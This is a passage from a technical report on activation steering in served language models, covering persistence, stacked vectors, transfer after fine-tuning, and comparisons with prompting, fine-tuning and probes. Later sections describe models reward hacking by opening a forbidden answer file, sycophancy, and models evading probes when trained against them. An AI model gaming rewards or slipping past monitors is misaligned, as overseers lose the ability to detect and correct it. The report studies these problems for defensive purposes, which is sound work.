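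An analysis of a single attention step by Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, gives an idea of how the effect could grow. Let s be the share of a token's attention that goes to steered tokens. If steering leaves the attention weights unchanged, then

change in what the token takes in = a · s · u

Here a is the steering strength and u is the steering direction after it passes through the attention step. If s rises from 0.1 early in a conversation to 0.8 after several steered replies, the change grows eightfold even though a stays the same. If the operator then sets a to zero for new tokens, the earlier steered tokens keep influencing the model until attention shifts to unsteered text. In a real model, steering also changes the attention weights, so the growth may not be this regular.

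Zhu and Zhu also measured how much of the effect lasts after steering stops. They steered only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. In four open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability. In one task, the model had to reason through a mathematics problem and then write the final answer in plain text, without the usual box. The brief steering at the start still influenced the format of that answer.

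The experiments do not show whether the effect persists through the altered internal states or through the words already written. Either way, setting the strength to zero in the middle of a conversation does not fully remove the effect of steering. Discarding the cache and recomputing it from the text would presumably remove the altered states but leave the words, so only a new conversation would remove both.

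### Conversations of five to twenty turns

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering only selected tokens would hold up better over several turns. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B malicious system prompts to conceal a failure or be cold towards a distressed user, and tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

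The simplest method added the same vector to every token. The two selective methods measured each token's reading along the steering direction and changed only the tokens with readings below a threshold. One raised each of these readings to a fixed target. The other reflected each one across the threshold, so a token just below it barely moved. The table illustrates the three methods with invented numbers.

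| Reading before steering | Fixed push of 4 | Raised to a target of 8 | Reflected across a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 6.2 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 4.9 | 8.9 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

In the conversations, the researchers used stronger reflections, which moved tokens three or four times as far as in the table.

One copy of the model played the steered assistant and another, unsteered, played the user. They held 20 five-turn conversations about honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations about compassion. In Llama, all three methods maintained the intended trait throughout, but with the fixed push, the compassionate replies became less coherent over the ten turns. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9. This share rose less with the target method and stayed stable with reflection. In the honesty conversations, it stayed below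 5% with every method, possibly because those conversations were shorter or because the trait was different.

An operator who measured only compassion would have seen nothing wrong. Selective steering also did harm that was not visible in the conversations. The target method for honesty lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%, a bigger drop than the fixed push caused, because much ordinary text fell below the honesty threshold and was steered too. Reflection lowered accuracy by only about three points.

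Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, of 20 turns, on Qwen3-8B in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They steered the model towards five concepts, tuned each method on the first reply, and then asked a fixed series of follow-up questions. They counted a reply as usable if a language model judged it fluent and related to the concept.

| Method | Usable first replies | Usable replies at turn 20 |
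|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, which adjusts activations at several layers | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 93% | 80% |
| Concept requested in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |

With the standard vector, made from the difference between averages, the model fell into repetition loops. Contrastive covariance steering, the researchers' own method, removes the parts of that vector along which other concepts, such as topic or writing style, also vary. Replies steered with this method still became less fluent, which a test of the target behaviour would miss. The share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, but the share that both expressed it and were fluent fell from 93% to 80%. The test covered only five concepts in one small model, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that the quality of the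 first reply is a poor guide to the quality of the twentieth.

### Which tokens receive the vector

Some laboratory tests steer both the prompt and the reply, while others steer only the reply. When Herbster and colleagues applied their fixed push to all tokens in Llama 3.3 70B, the honesty score rose from 24 to 75 out of 100, but it rose only to 38 when they steered the reply alone. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tested how strong each kind of steering could be before the text broke down. In a Llama model, the limit was 3 for steering all tokens and 80 for steering only the output, compared with 3 and 50 in a Gemma model.

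Caching could unintentionally change this arrangement. Belitsky and colleagues note that software can compute the cache for a system prompt once and reuse it for many requests. This suggests that if the cache is computed without steering, customers would get a weaker effect than the test showed. If it is computed with steering, customers who should get the ordinary model would get partly steered answers.

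### Models that counteract steering

A model can also drop the steered behaviour partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain something while steering them towards an unrelated SAE feature at every token. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

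Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. In four smaller models, the rate of successful restarts was below 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 replies without steering. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude replies in which a model drifted back to the question without comment.

This does not require the model to detect the steering itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic opening, it restarted more often than the steered model and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic text alone is thus enough to trigger a restart. What happens afterwards is harder to explain. The researchers compared how relevant the steered model's text was after different openings:

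- With no opening supplied, the score was 8.7.
- After an on-topic opening as long as the model's own correction, it was 30.4.
- In the text that followed a natural restart, it was 54.5.

Recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

The effect of steering may vary over time and with the system prompt. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic, the rate of successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. An operator who includes a similar line might weaken their own steering without realizing it. The researchers warn that the same mechanism could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer, although they did not test this. They also chose steering strengths that ruined most first attempts. A gentle push towards shorter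 answers gives the model much less to correct, so the 3.8% figure should not be applied to it.

### Models that report steering

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report a change to their activations. Lindsey told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into them, then added a concept's direction to their activations on some trials but not others. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes identified the trials with an injection and named the concept, such as "all caps". It reported the injection immediately, so it was not inferring the change from a long stretch of strange text, as a model could in the experiments by McKenzie and colleagues. Some other models also identified injections and named the concepts, but less often.

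These trials made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, told the model that half the trials contained an injected thought and asked whether it detected one. Customers do not normally ask this, and nobody has shown how often a steered assistant would mention the steering unprompted. Still, a model may detect that it is being steered, and a user who asks about it may get a different answer than the unsteered model would give. This matters most when the operator wants to keep the steering secret.

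### Several directions at once

A service might steer for short answers, a formal tone and fewer false refusals at the same time. If it adds two directions v₁ and v₂, each of length one, with strengths a₁ and a₂, then

change in the first feature's reading = a₁ + a₂(v₁·v₂)

Suppose two steering vectors of unit length are each added at strength 4. If they are perpendicular, the activation's component along the first rises by 4. If their dot product is −0.5, it rises by only 2, because the second vector cancels half of the first one's effect. Perpendicular vectors still add to the total disturbance. Three of equal length sum to a vector about 1.7 times as long as one of them, so three strengths that were each acceptable alone may be too much together.

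Experiments on combining steering vectors have produced mixed results. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) found that vectors for single behaviours worked, but when they were merged into one vector, only myopia, a preference for short-term rewards, changed substantially in the intended direction. Adding the vectors separately at different places in the model worked better. According to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), some earlier studies found that combined vectors interfere destructively, while others found mild success. In its own experiments with vectors for language, jailbreaking and conciseness, vectors closer to perpendicular combined more successfully.

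This makes the angle between two directions a useful first check, but it cannot replace testing the two together. Later layers can still link perpendicular directions, as the experiments on side effects showed. Xenos and colleagues cite Bhandari and colleagues (2026), who found that making directions perpendicular did not guarantee that the behaviours stayed independent.

Choosing strengths one behaviour at a time is also common. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) did so for its baseline, using the same multiplier for every behaviour and summing the vectors. An operator who copies this procedure has not tested the summed vector. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten directions that customers can switch on and off make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Tools such as vLLM-Hook, which accept different settings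 for each request, make it easy to offer far more combinations than anyone has tested. The simplest remedy is to offer only a short list of tested combinations.

### New weights

Fine-tuning can change what a steering vector does even when the model's architecture stays the same. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores hid this difference. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours become entangled. The workshop was devoted to small-scale experiments, which are weak evidence of how common the problem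 is in large models.

Other vectors have kept working after fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with the honesty vector from the original model raised the score to between 74.6% and 79.4%. The steering only partly corrected the broader damage, reducing the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that vectors made for Llama 2 7B Chat also worked on two related fine-tuned models, one of them a Chinese-language model.

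A vector moved to another model often keeps only part of its benefit. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improved mathematical reasoning in instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned models and applied them to the corresponding base models. In the reported cases, these gave between 28% and 74% of the gain that the base models got from their own vectors. Most operators would instead move a vector from an older model to a more heavily trained one, where the loss could differ.

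A vector that has no effect in the old model may also have one in the new model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) used the base model's activations to compute a direction for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Adding the direction to the base model produced no backtracking, but adding it to the reasoning-finetuned version reliably did. A test that finds no side effects in the old model therefore doesn't show that the vector is safe in the new one.

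Transferring a steering direction to a model of a different size or family takes more work. *VERS* transferred a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to others in the same family with up to 235 billion, but it had to fit a mapping between the models' activations and choose a new steering strength for each model. The direction shortened reasoning by 30–35% on a set of mathematics problems at all four sizes. Herbster and colleagues found that the best layers for steering were 29–40% of the way through Llama but about halfway through Qwen, and concluded that each new architecture needs its own search for the best layers.

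### New feature dictionaries

The features an SAE learns depend on its training text as well as on the model. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, trained SAEs on activations from the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using different text. The SAE trained on web text could not reconstruct the model's refusal direction from a few interpretable features, and its most relevant feature steered refusals less effectively than the direction itself. An SAE trained on chat data produced better features for steering refusals. If an operator's SAE seems to have no feature for a behaviour, the reason may be the SAE's training text rather than the model.

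If the operator steers by clamping, replacing the SAE can change the answers even though the model has not changed. This is because clamping uses the SAE's reading at every token. Steering that only adds a stored vector keeps the same effect, since the SAE is not used once the vector exists.

### When to test again

The following table is an inference from these experiments, not an established standard.

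| Change to the service | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Layer, strength, intended effect and side effects |
| New SAE | Newly chosen features, and any existing intervention that uses clamping |
| Another vector on the same request | The whole combination, including fluency and refusals |
| Different tokens steered, or a reused cache | Strength, intended effect and fluency |
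| Longer conversations | Fluency and repetition up to the new limit |
| New system prompt | Whether the effect lasts through the whole reply |

Published research offers little guidance on how to log steering, release it gradually or withdraw it in a live service. Even the evidence on speed is limited. Herbster and colleagues found no measurable slowdown when steering Llama 3.3 70B, but they processed one request at a time and made no claim about servers that handle many requests at once.

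Because the effects of steering persist, operators could take two precautions, though no study here tested them. They could log the model version, vector, layer, strength, steered tokens and any cache reuse with each reply, since a fault is hard to reproduce without these details. Operators who first release steering to a small share of traffic could also assign whole conversations, rather than individual requests, to the steered or unsteered group. Otherwise, steered replies would end up in the history of unsteered ones, and the comparison would understate the effect of steering.

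## Steering compared with prompting, fine-tuning and monitoring

An operator who wants shorter answers can ask for them in the prompt or fine-tune the model instead of steering it. A monitor can catch faults without changing how the model writes. Steering's risks are worth taking only where it does something these methods can't, or does it with fewer resources.

### The case for steering

In 2024, Goodfire argued for steering by pointing to problems with prompting and fine-tuning. Developers who keep rewording a prompt soon gain little, and each new wording can break something that worked before. Goodfire described a prompt as an indirect attempt to activate certain features, so a developer might as well adjust them directly. Fine-tuning takes data, skill and money, and the model can learn accidental patterns in the data that are hard to trace. Goodfire also said its customers preferred to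 switch quickly to newer models rather than invest in fine-tuning. Steering only partly helps with that, since a steering vector also needs retesting on each new model.

Another argument for steering is that fine-tuning can make a model less safe. The web page for *CorrSteer* (2025), a steering method, cites Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning on a few hostile examples can undo a model's safety training, and Guan and colleagues (2025), who found that even harmless data can bring back blocked abilities. This is a real drawback, but steering towards JSON also weakened refusals. Steering's clearer advantage is that an operator who discovers the damage can switch the steering off at once.

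### How CorrSteer counted side effects

According to the same web page, steering offers the gains of fine-tuning with half the side effects. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) let a model answer questions, recorded which SAE features were active as it wrote, and picked the feature in each layer whose activity correlated most strongly with correct answers. They then added those features, each at its average strength on correct answers. With a ready-made SAE and 4,000 examples, the procedure took about nine minutes on one graphics card, which supports the claim that steering is quick.

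Their measure of side effects is

side effect ratio = right answers that became wrong ÷ all answers that changed between right and wrong

The table shows the result on MMLU for Gemma 2 2B, which scored 52.2% before either change.

| | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 697 | 1,616 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 182 | 1,108 |
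| Side effect ratio | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Steering and fine-tuning each produced a net gain of a little over 500 correct answers on this exam, but fine-tuning made six times as many right answers wrong as steering did. The phrase "half the side effects" therefore understates steering's advantage here.

But the ratio counts only mistakes on the exam whose score the researchers were trying to improve. If the steered model had become ruder or stopped refusing harmful requests, the ratio would be the same. In one of their own experiments, steering the model to refuse harmful requests raised refusals on one test from 46% to 60%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 21.9%. A ratio computed only on the harmful requests would not include that second increase.

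Cho and colleagues also ran fine-tuning on only three of their eight tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, the ratios were nearly equal (0.44 for steering and 0.46 for fine-tuning), and fine-tuning reached 35% accuracy against 31% for steering. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 54% to 47% with fine-tuning and to 40% with steering, though the steering result varied greatly between runs. Steering also had the higher ratio on that test. A version of CorrSteer that dropped unhelpful features lost only about one point. The finding is therefore good evidence about one multiple-choice exam in one small model, but weak evidence that steering has fewer side effects in general.

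### AxBench and the challenge from prompting

Prompting is a harder rival because it costs almost nothing. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. It covers 500 concepts and includes Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The overall score, which Yang and colleagues also used in their comparison of languages, combines grades from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance (R) and fluency (F):

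score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

Prompting and other simple methods beat steering with SAE features. An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one graded 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into gibberish.

The benchmark measures how well a method inserts a given topic into a model's answers. Its instructions for writing example answers require the concept to appear "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", which an operator wouldn't want from a customer service model. A poor score on this benchmark doesn't prove that steering is poor at a different task, such as shortening answers.

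Later work has changed the ranking. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought SAE steering close to LoRA by using supervision to select and label the features. Badly chosen features therefore partly explain the original result, although the extra supervision removes some of the convenience that made steering attractive. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained its steering to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. It scored higher than prompting on both Gemma models, though its answers were noticeably less relevant on the smaller one. In October 2026, Xenos and colleagues found that prompting still outperformed their own method on AxBench, but their method led on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models they used.

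Prompting does better than steering again when the comparison includes more side effects. Yang and colleagues averaged 11 measures of damage, including fluency, exam scores, bias and jailbreaks. In both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, no steering method made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also doing more damage. The next table gives some of their results for the 2B model, as changes in the three grades on English prompts. Retention is the share of the overall improvement that remained in four other languages.

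| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Steering trained to imitate a prompt | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Steering with the difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The last row matters most for an operator new to steering, because the difference between averages is the easiest vector to make. It had a third of the prompt's effect and did more damage. The trained method had the strongest effect of the four, so it may suit an operator who needs a concept to come through more clearly than it would with a prompt and can accept less relevant answers.

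The average of 11 measures hides some exceptions, since individual steering methods beat prompting on particular abilities and weak steering sometimes improved untargeted scores. But the overall result agrees with Sprejer and colleagues' finding that prompting for a behaviour left exam scores intact.

### Where a prompt is not enough

Prompting works only if the model follows the prompt, and small models often don't. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to make Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B write in German, Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese.

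Prompting worked better than steering for translation. It produced the right language about 97% of the time, compared with 92% for steering, and its translations matched the reference texts much more closely. The steered translations were mostly correct, but the models kept generating text after the translation. For example, after translating a sentence about a spacecraft into Japanese, Llama added a passage about the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Users would see this extra text, so it counts as damage even if the translation is fine.

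Steering did better when Llama had to read a passage and question in English and answer in another language. The table shows the results for 100 questions per language.

| | Prompt only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German: right language | 36% | 38% | 84% |
| German: correct and in German | 27% | 27% | 60% |
| Spanish: right language | 29% | 80% | 95% |
| Spanish: correct and in Spanish | 18% | 44% | 64% |
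| Chinese: right language | 20% | 82% | 96% |
| Chinese: correct and in Chinese | 13% | 46% | 55% |

Using both was clearly best in every language. However, these were base models, which lack chat models' training in following instructions, so prompting would probably do better in the models that operators normally serve. Zwirner and colleagues also reported only the best-performing feature for each language, which favours steering.

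*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) compared steering with prompting as ways to change the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of summaries of chats, news and scientific papers. It tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. In the smaller models, steering generally changed the summaries more than prompting did. In the larger ones, the two were about equally effective, and prompting did almost no harm to quality.

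Under strong steering, the models invented facts to suit the requested tone, such as happy events that were not in the article. At even higher strengths, they repeated words related to the target. The invented facts are more dangerous than the repetition because the summary still reads well. They were more common when steering for sentiment than for readability. Larger models stayed faithful to the source at strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones.

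Combining prompting with steering allowed weaker steering. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 changed sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 alone. At the same strength, the combination can damage a summary more than steering alone does, so the benefit comes from lowering the strength. *Steer Like the LLM* also found that adding steering to a prompt made models follow instructions better, though some models became somewhat less coherent.

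In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, neither a prompt nor moderate steering alone made the model's summaries much more toxic, but the two together did. An operator who tests a steering vector only with benign prompts would miss what it does when a user is also pushing the model toward the same behavior.

### Flagging answers without changing them

A probe can use the same feature direction as steering without adding anything to the activations. In September 2026, Goodfire described probes for reward hacking that use a difference between averages, computed from simple synthetic coding examples. That difference could also be used as a steering vector.

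Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, which are much larger than the models in most steering experiments. It counted reward hacking in 50–96% of runs on three tests of AI agents, using a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. The probes caught cases that a second language model missed when reading the models' written reasoning, and they cost far less to run.

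A probe doesn't change the model's computation, so it can't make the model less capable, weaken its refusals or push it into unfamiliar internal states.

The operator decides what to do after an alarm, and that choice carries its own risks. Blocking every flagged answer fails honest users, who may account for most of the alarms when harmful requests are rare, and missed cases still get through. Monitoring also can't make ordinary answers shorter or friendlier. But Rakuten and Anthropic have regularly used it commercially to catch specific faults, and steering has no comparable record.

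### Using features during training

Feature signals can also change a model before anyone uses it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, published by Goodfire in November, added them to several kinds of training. In the simplest case, the reward for each attempt at a task becomes

new reward = task reward − λ · probe score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles and left the answer in a file that the model was told not to open. With the task reward alone, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten training updates. With the penalty, cheating nearly vanished and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. On chess puzzles, which were not used in training, the model trained without the penalty cheated 99% of the time, and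 the models trained with it cheated at most 0.4% of the time.

Another experiment dealt with sycophancy, the habit of giving in when a user objects. The OLMo 3 models pick it up from training data in which a language model judged fewer than 1% of examples to be sycophantic, so deleting those examples hardly helps. Fel and colleagues instead penalised the square of

reliance = (g·v)(h·v)

The first factor is how sensitive the model's preference between two answers is to the feature, and the second is the feature's reading. Their product is the feature's contribution to the preference, so a sensitivity of 0.5 and a reading of 2 give a contribution of 1. With this penalty, the 7B model kept most of the benefits of training without becoming more sycophantic, and the method also worked in 13B and 32B models.

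The formula also shows a danger in training, which can bring reliance to zero by reducing either factor. If the sensitivity falls, the model stops using the feature but a monitor can still detect it, whereas if the reading falls, the monitor may no longer detect it. Some critics oppose this whole approach for that reason. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that training against an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that developers need more ways to train good behaviour when it is hard to specify.

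The puzzle experiment supports both sides in part. When training used the probe's score only as a reward, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to between 87% and 90%. When training also adjusted the weights directly to lower the score, accuracy fell to 57%, barely better than guessing. Cheating disappeared in both cases, so the researchers could not tell from the model's behaviour whether their monitor still worked. A newly fitted probe recovered 97–98% accuracy. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retraining probes restored detection.

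Refitting may not always be enough. In a toy network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed a feature's direction while training continued. When they did this at least every ten steps, a linear probe could find almost nothing, but the network kept using the information in a nonlinear form that a more flexible probe could still read. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models easily evaded simple probes as their responses grew longer during training, so the researchers used a more elaborate design.

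Training on features also has ordinary side effects. Fel and colleagues cut the harmfulness scores of two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models then refused 14–20% of harmless requests that sounded risky, up from 2%. With longer training, some answers turned into moral lectures. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports a reduction in hallucinations "without off-target effects", and Goodfire's company page *Large Language Models* gives the figure as 58% in Gemma 3 12B, with no loss on performance benchmarks. As with CorrSteer, the evidence that there were no side effects covers only what was measured.

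The main attraction for an operator is that they no longer have to worry about cached prompts, stacked vectors or drifting strengths, and can test the finished model like any other. But the operator must be able to train the model, and must keep the old weights in case the change has to be undone. Nobody has published a test of the method at frontier scale. Booth says the models in Goodfire's experiments were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, and quotes the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra as saying that the method's usefulness depends partly on whether the gains justify the human work of finding and interpreting the features.

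### Choosing between them

Prompting is the best first choice for any behaviour the model reliably produces on request. It did the least damage relative to its effect in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, and it works without access to the weights.

If the model follows the prompt only some of the time, as Llama 3.1 8B did when asked to answer in Spanish, adding weak steering to the prompt is a better next step than using strong steering alone. The best evidence for this is on language and style in small open models. Steering also makes sense as a temporary patch or for adjusting a trait by degrees, because it is easy to change and remove. Steering is a poor choice for factual summaries if the strength needed makes the model invent things.

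Fine-tuning is the right tool when the model lacks knowledge, as Goodfire acknowledged even while arguing for steering. It can also work better when accuracy on a fixed task matters most, as on MMLU-Pro, but the operator should retest the model's refusals afterwards.

When the problem is an occasional bad answer, such as one that leaks personal data, a monitor is usually better than steering because it doesn't change the other answers. A developer who sees the fault emerging during training can try penalising it then. Afterwards, the developer needs to check the old probe against fresh examples and fit a new one if it has stopped working.

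## Matching each use to the strength of its evidence

An operator who chooses steering over a prompt or a monitor still has to decide how much to test it before release. This depends on how much harm a failure could do, what the tests so far have shown, and the conditions they were run under.

### Why the evidence belongs to a setting

An intervention's evidence level is the strongest kind of test it has passed, together with the conditions of that test, including the model version, layer, direction, strength and prompts. The statement "The conciseness feature is validated" omits all of these conditions. A usable statement would be "In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding a particular vector at layer 14 with strength 1 shortened the answers to 500 English customer questions, and accuracy on three named exams fell by less than 3 points."

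Small changes in steering strength can change the result. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with a feature labelled as the effects of coffee on health, and prompted the model with "My favorite drink is". At a strength of 5, the model wrote about coffee. At 6, it wrote about a cup of hot tea before mentioning coffee, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. They also found three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, that shared the label "references to coffee" but activated on different words and steered the model differently. These are single examples, but they show why a label and one successful test are not enough to describe an intervention.

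Results depend on the model as well as the layer. Raj used the same recipe in four models and found that the best layers were between 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, but between 17 and 19 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has only 28. With losses limited to 3 percentage points, 12 of Qwen's 14 settings kept both their effect and their accuracy on fresh questions, compared with 8 of 14 for Mistral 7B.

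A statement of evidence also has to list what the researchers measured. Raj's settings protected accuracy on three exams, but accuracy on another test, GSM8K, fell by about 10 points on average. That test used only 64 questions, so just 14 of the 56 individual results clearly showed a loss.

The effect of steering can also depend on the form of the answer. On multiple-choice questions, hallucination steering worked in both directions. In free-form writing, steering towards hallucination or away from it slightly raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Multiple-choice results alone are therefore of little use to an operator whose model writes free-form text for customers.

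### What the existing proposals would catch

Researchers have proposed several ways to judge such interventions, and two failures from earlier experiments make a good test of these proposals. In Phi-3 Mini, strongly clamping a refusal feature also made the model refuse most harmless prompts and do much worse on exams. In Llama 3.1 8B, Goyal and Daumé's steering against false refusals looked successful on every test except the one for safety on disguised requests.

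The simplest proposal is to pair each use with a check for side effects. It comes from *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

| Use | Main measure | Side-effect check | Example tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | Accuracy, and how often the model reflects on its work | General abilities | GSM8K, AIME25 |
| Safety | Refusal rate, and success rate of attacks | Over-refusal | SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench |
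| Knowledge editing | Share of edits that succeed | Whether unrelated facts stay the same, and fluency | CounterFact, ZsRE |

The over-refusal check would have caught the Phi-3 setting, but the operator would not have learned that the model had also become much worse at exams, because the safety row contains no test of general ability. Zhang and colleagues describe the table as preliminary and minimal, and it is more useful as a reminder to check something besides the target than as a full list.

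In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluate steering in a way that is closer to a release decision. They choose one steering strength for each method using separate data, keep it fixed, and apply three gates. The first tests whether steering changes the target behaviour, the second whether the model keeps its general abilities, and the third whether the target effect survives changes such as role-play instructions, translation or encoded text.

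Some steering methods failed before any stress test. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the model gave the intended answer to 58% of questions about hallucination without steering. Two methods raised this to 84% and 88%, while two others lowered it to 28%. Role-play instructions reduced the score of one of the successful methods from 0.78 to 0.67, although the same method's score hardly changed in Qwen 2.5 7B.

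The second gate includes MMLU, so it would probably have stopped the Phi-3 setting. Goyal and Daumé's intervention might have passed all three gates. The third gate measures the target effect, which carried over very well to harder harmless prompts, but it does not measure the neighbouring safeguard that the intervention damaged. Yang and colleagues also point out that the benchmark does not measure side effects on language quality or safety.

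Ding and colleagues choose the steering strength that gives the most control, regardless of how much ability the model loses. Raj chooses the strength with the largest effect that keeps this loss within a set limit. Raj's rule suits an operator better, because a method that fails the second gate at its strongest setting might pass at a weaker one.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, add a comparison with other tools. They want researchers to judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible. For methods that change a model's output, they propose four criteria:

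- The method does better than ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning.
- The components it changes really do cause the behaviour.
- The result holds across models, inputs and random variations.
- Unrelated behaviours stay the same.

The first criterion matters because an intervention that passes every safety test is still pointless if a sentence in the prompt would do the same job. The last criterion is incomplete because refusing harmful requests is closely related to refusing harmless ones, and an operator who checked only unrelated behaviours would miss the failure that Goyal and Daumé found.

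Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* is the most demanding proposal. It assesses SAE features as a class under five headings taken from fields such as neuroscience, measurement theory and pharmacology. Most features get its lowest verdict, "Proposed", and the best features come close to the next verdict up, "Causally suggestive". Under pharmacology, it lists selectivity as "not tested" and robustness across kinds of prompt as "unknown".

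This criticism is too harsh on the literature as a whole, because Anthropic measured exam accuracy and social bias for 29 features in 2024. Some of the criteria matter more to scientists than to operators, such as whether a second SAE, trained from a different random start, would find the same feature. If it would not, there is reason to doubt that the model itself uses the feature, but an operator who has already stored and tested a vector can keep using it.

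None of the four proposals separately requires robust specificity, meaning that related safeguards still work on shifted prompts. The survey comes closest, by counting successful attacks. Operators who serve the public should add this test, since some users will disguise harmful requests.

### How far the comparison with drug approval holds

Ronge and colleagues compare steering to medicine. Regulators approve drugs without a complete account of how each one affects every molecular pathway. They require evidence of a drug's effects on varied groups of patients, a record of side effects, and a protocol others can follow. By the same reasoning, researchers should ask what changing a feature does, and how reliably they can predict the effect, before they ask what the feature represents.

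The comparison with drug approval works well for steering strength, because regulators approve a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose. Pharmacologists call the range between the smallest dose that helps and the dose that does harm the "therapeutic window", and Mechanistic Validity applies the term to steering. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the window was very narrow, because the model lost its fluency at about the strength where it first mentioned the tower.

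Steering is also easier to test than a drug, because an operator can run thousands of prompts with and without steering at no risk to anyone.

In other respects the comparison is too reassuring:

- **The patient changes.** Human bodies are much the same during a trial and ten years later. An operator may replace the model within months, and the old results then describe a different system.
- **Some users want the side effect.** Patients do not disguise themselves to provoke a bad reaction, but people who want harmful answers do rewrite their requests until one works.
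- **The people at risk may not know.** Patients normally know which drugs they take. Customers often cannot tell that a model is steered, and a harmful answer can injure someone who never used it.
- **Nobody independent decides.** The company that wants to release a steering vector usually also designs the tests and judges the results.

An operator can therefore borrow the idea of approving one use at one dose. But approval for a steering vector should lapse when the model changes, and testing should include attempts by people or programs to make the vector fail.

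### Five levels of evidence

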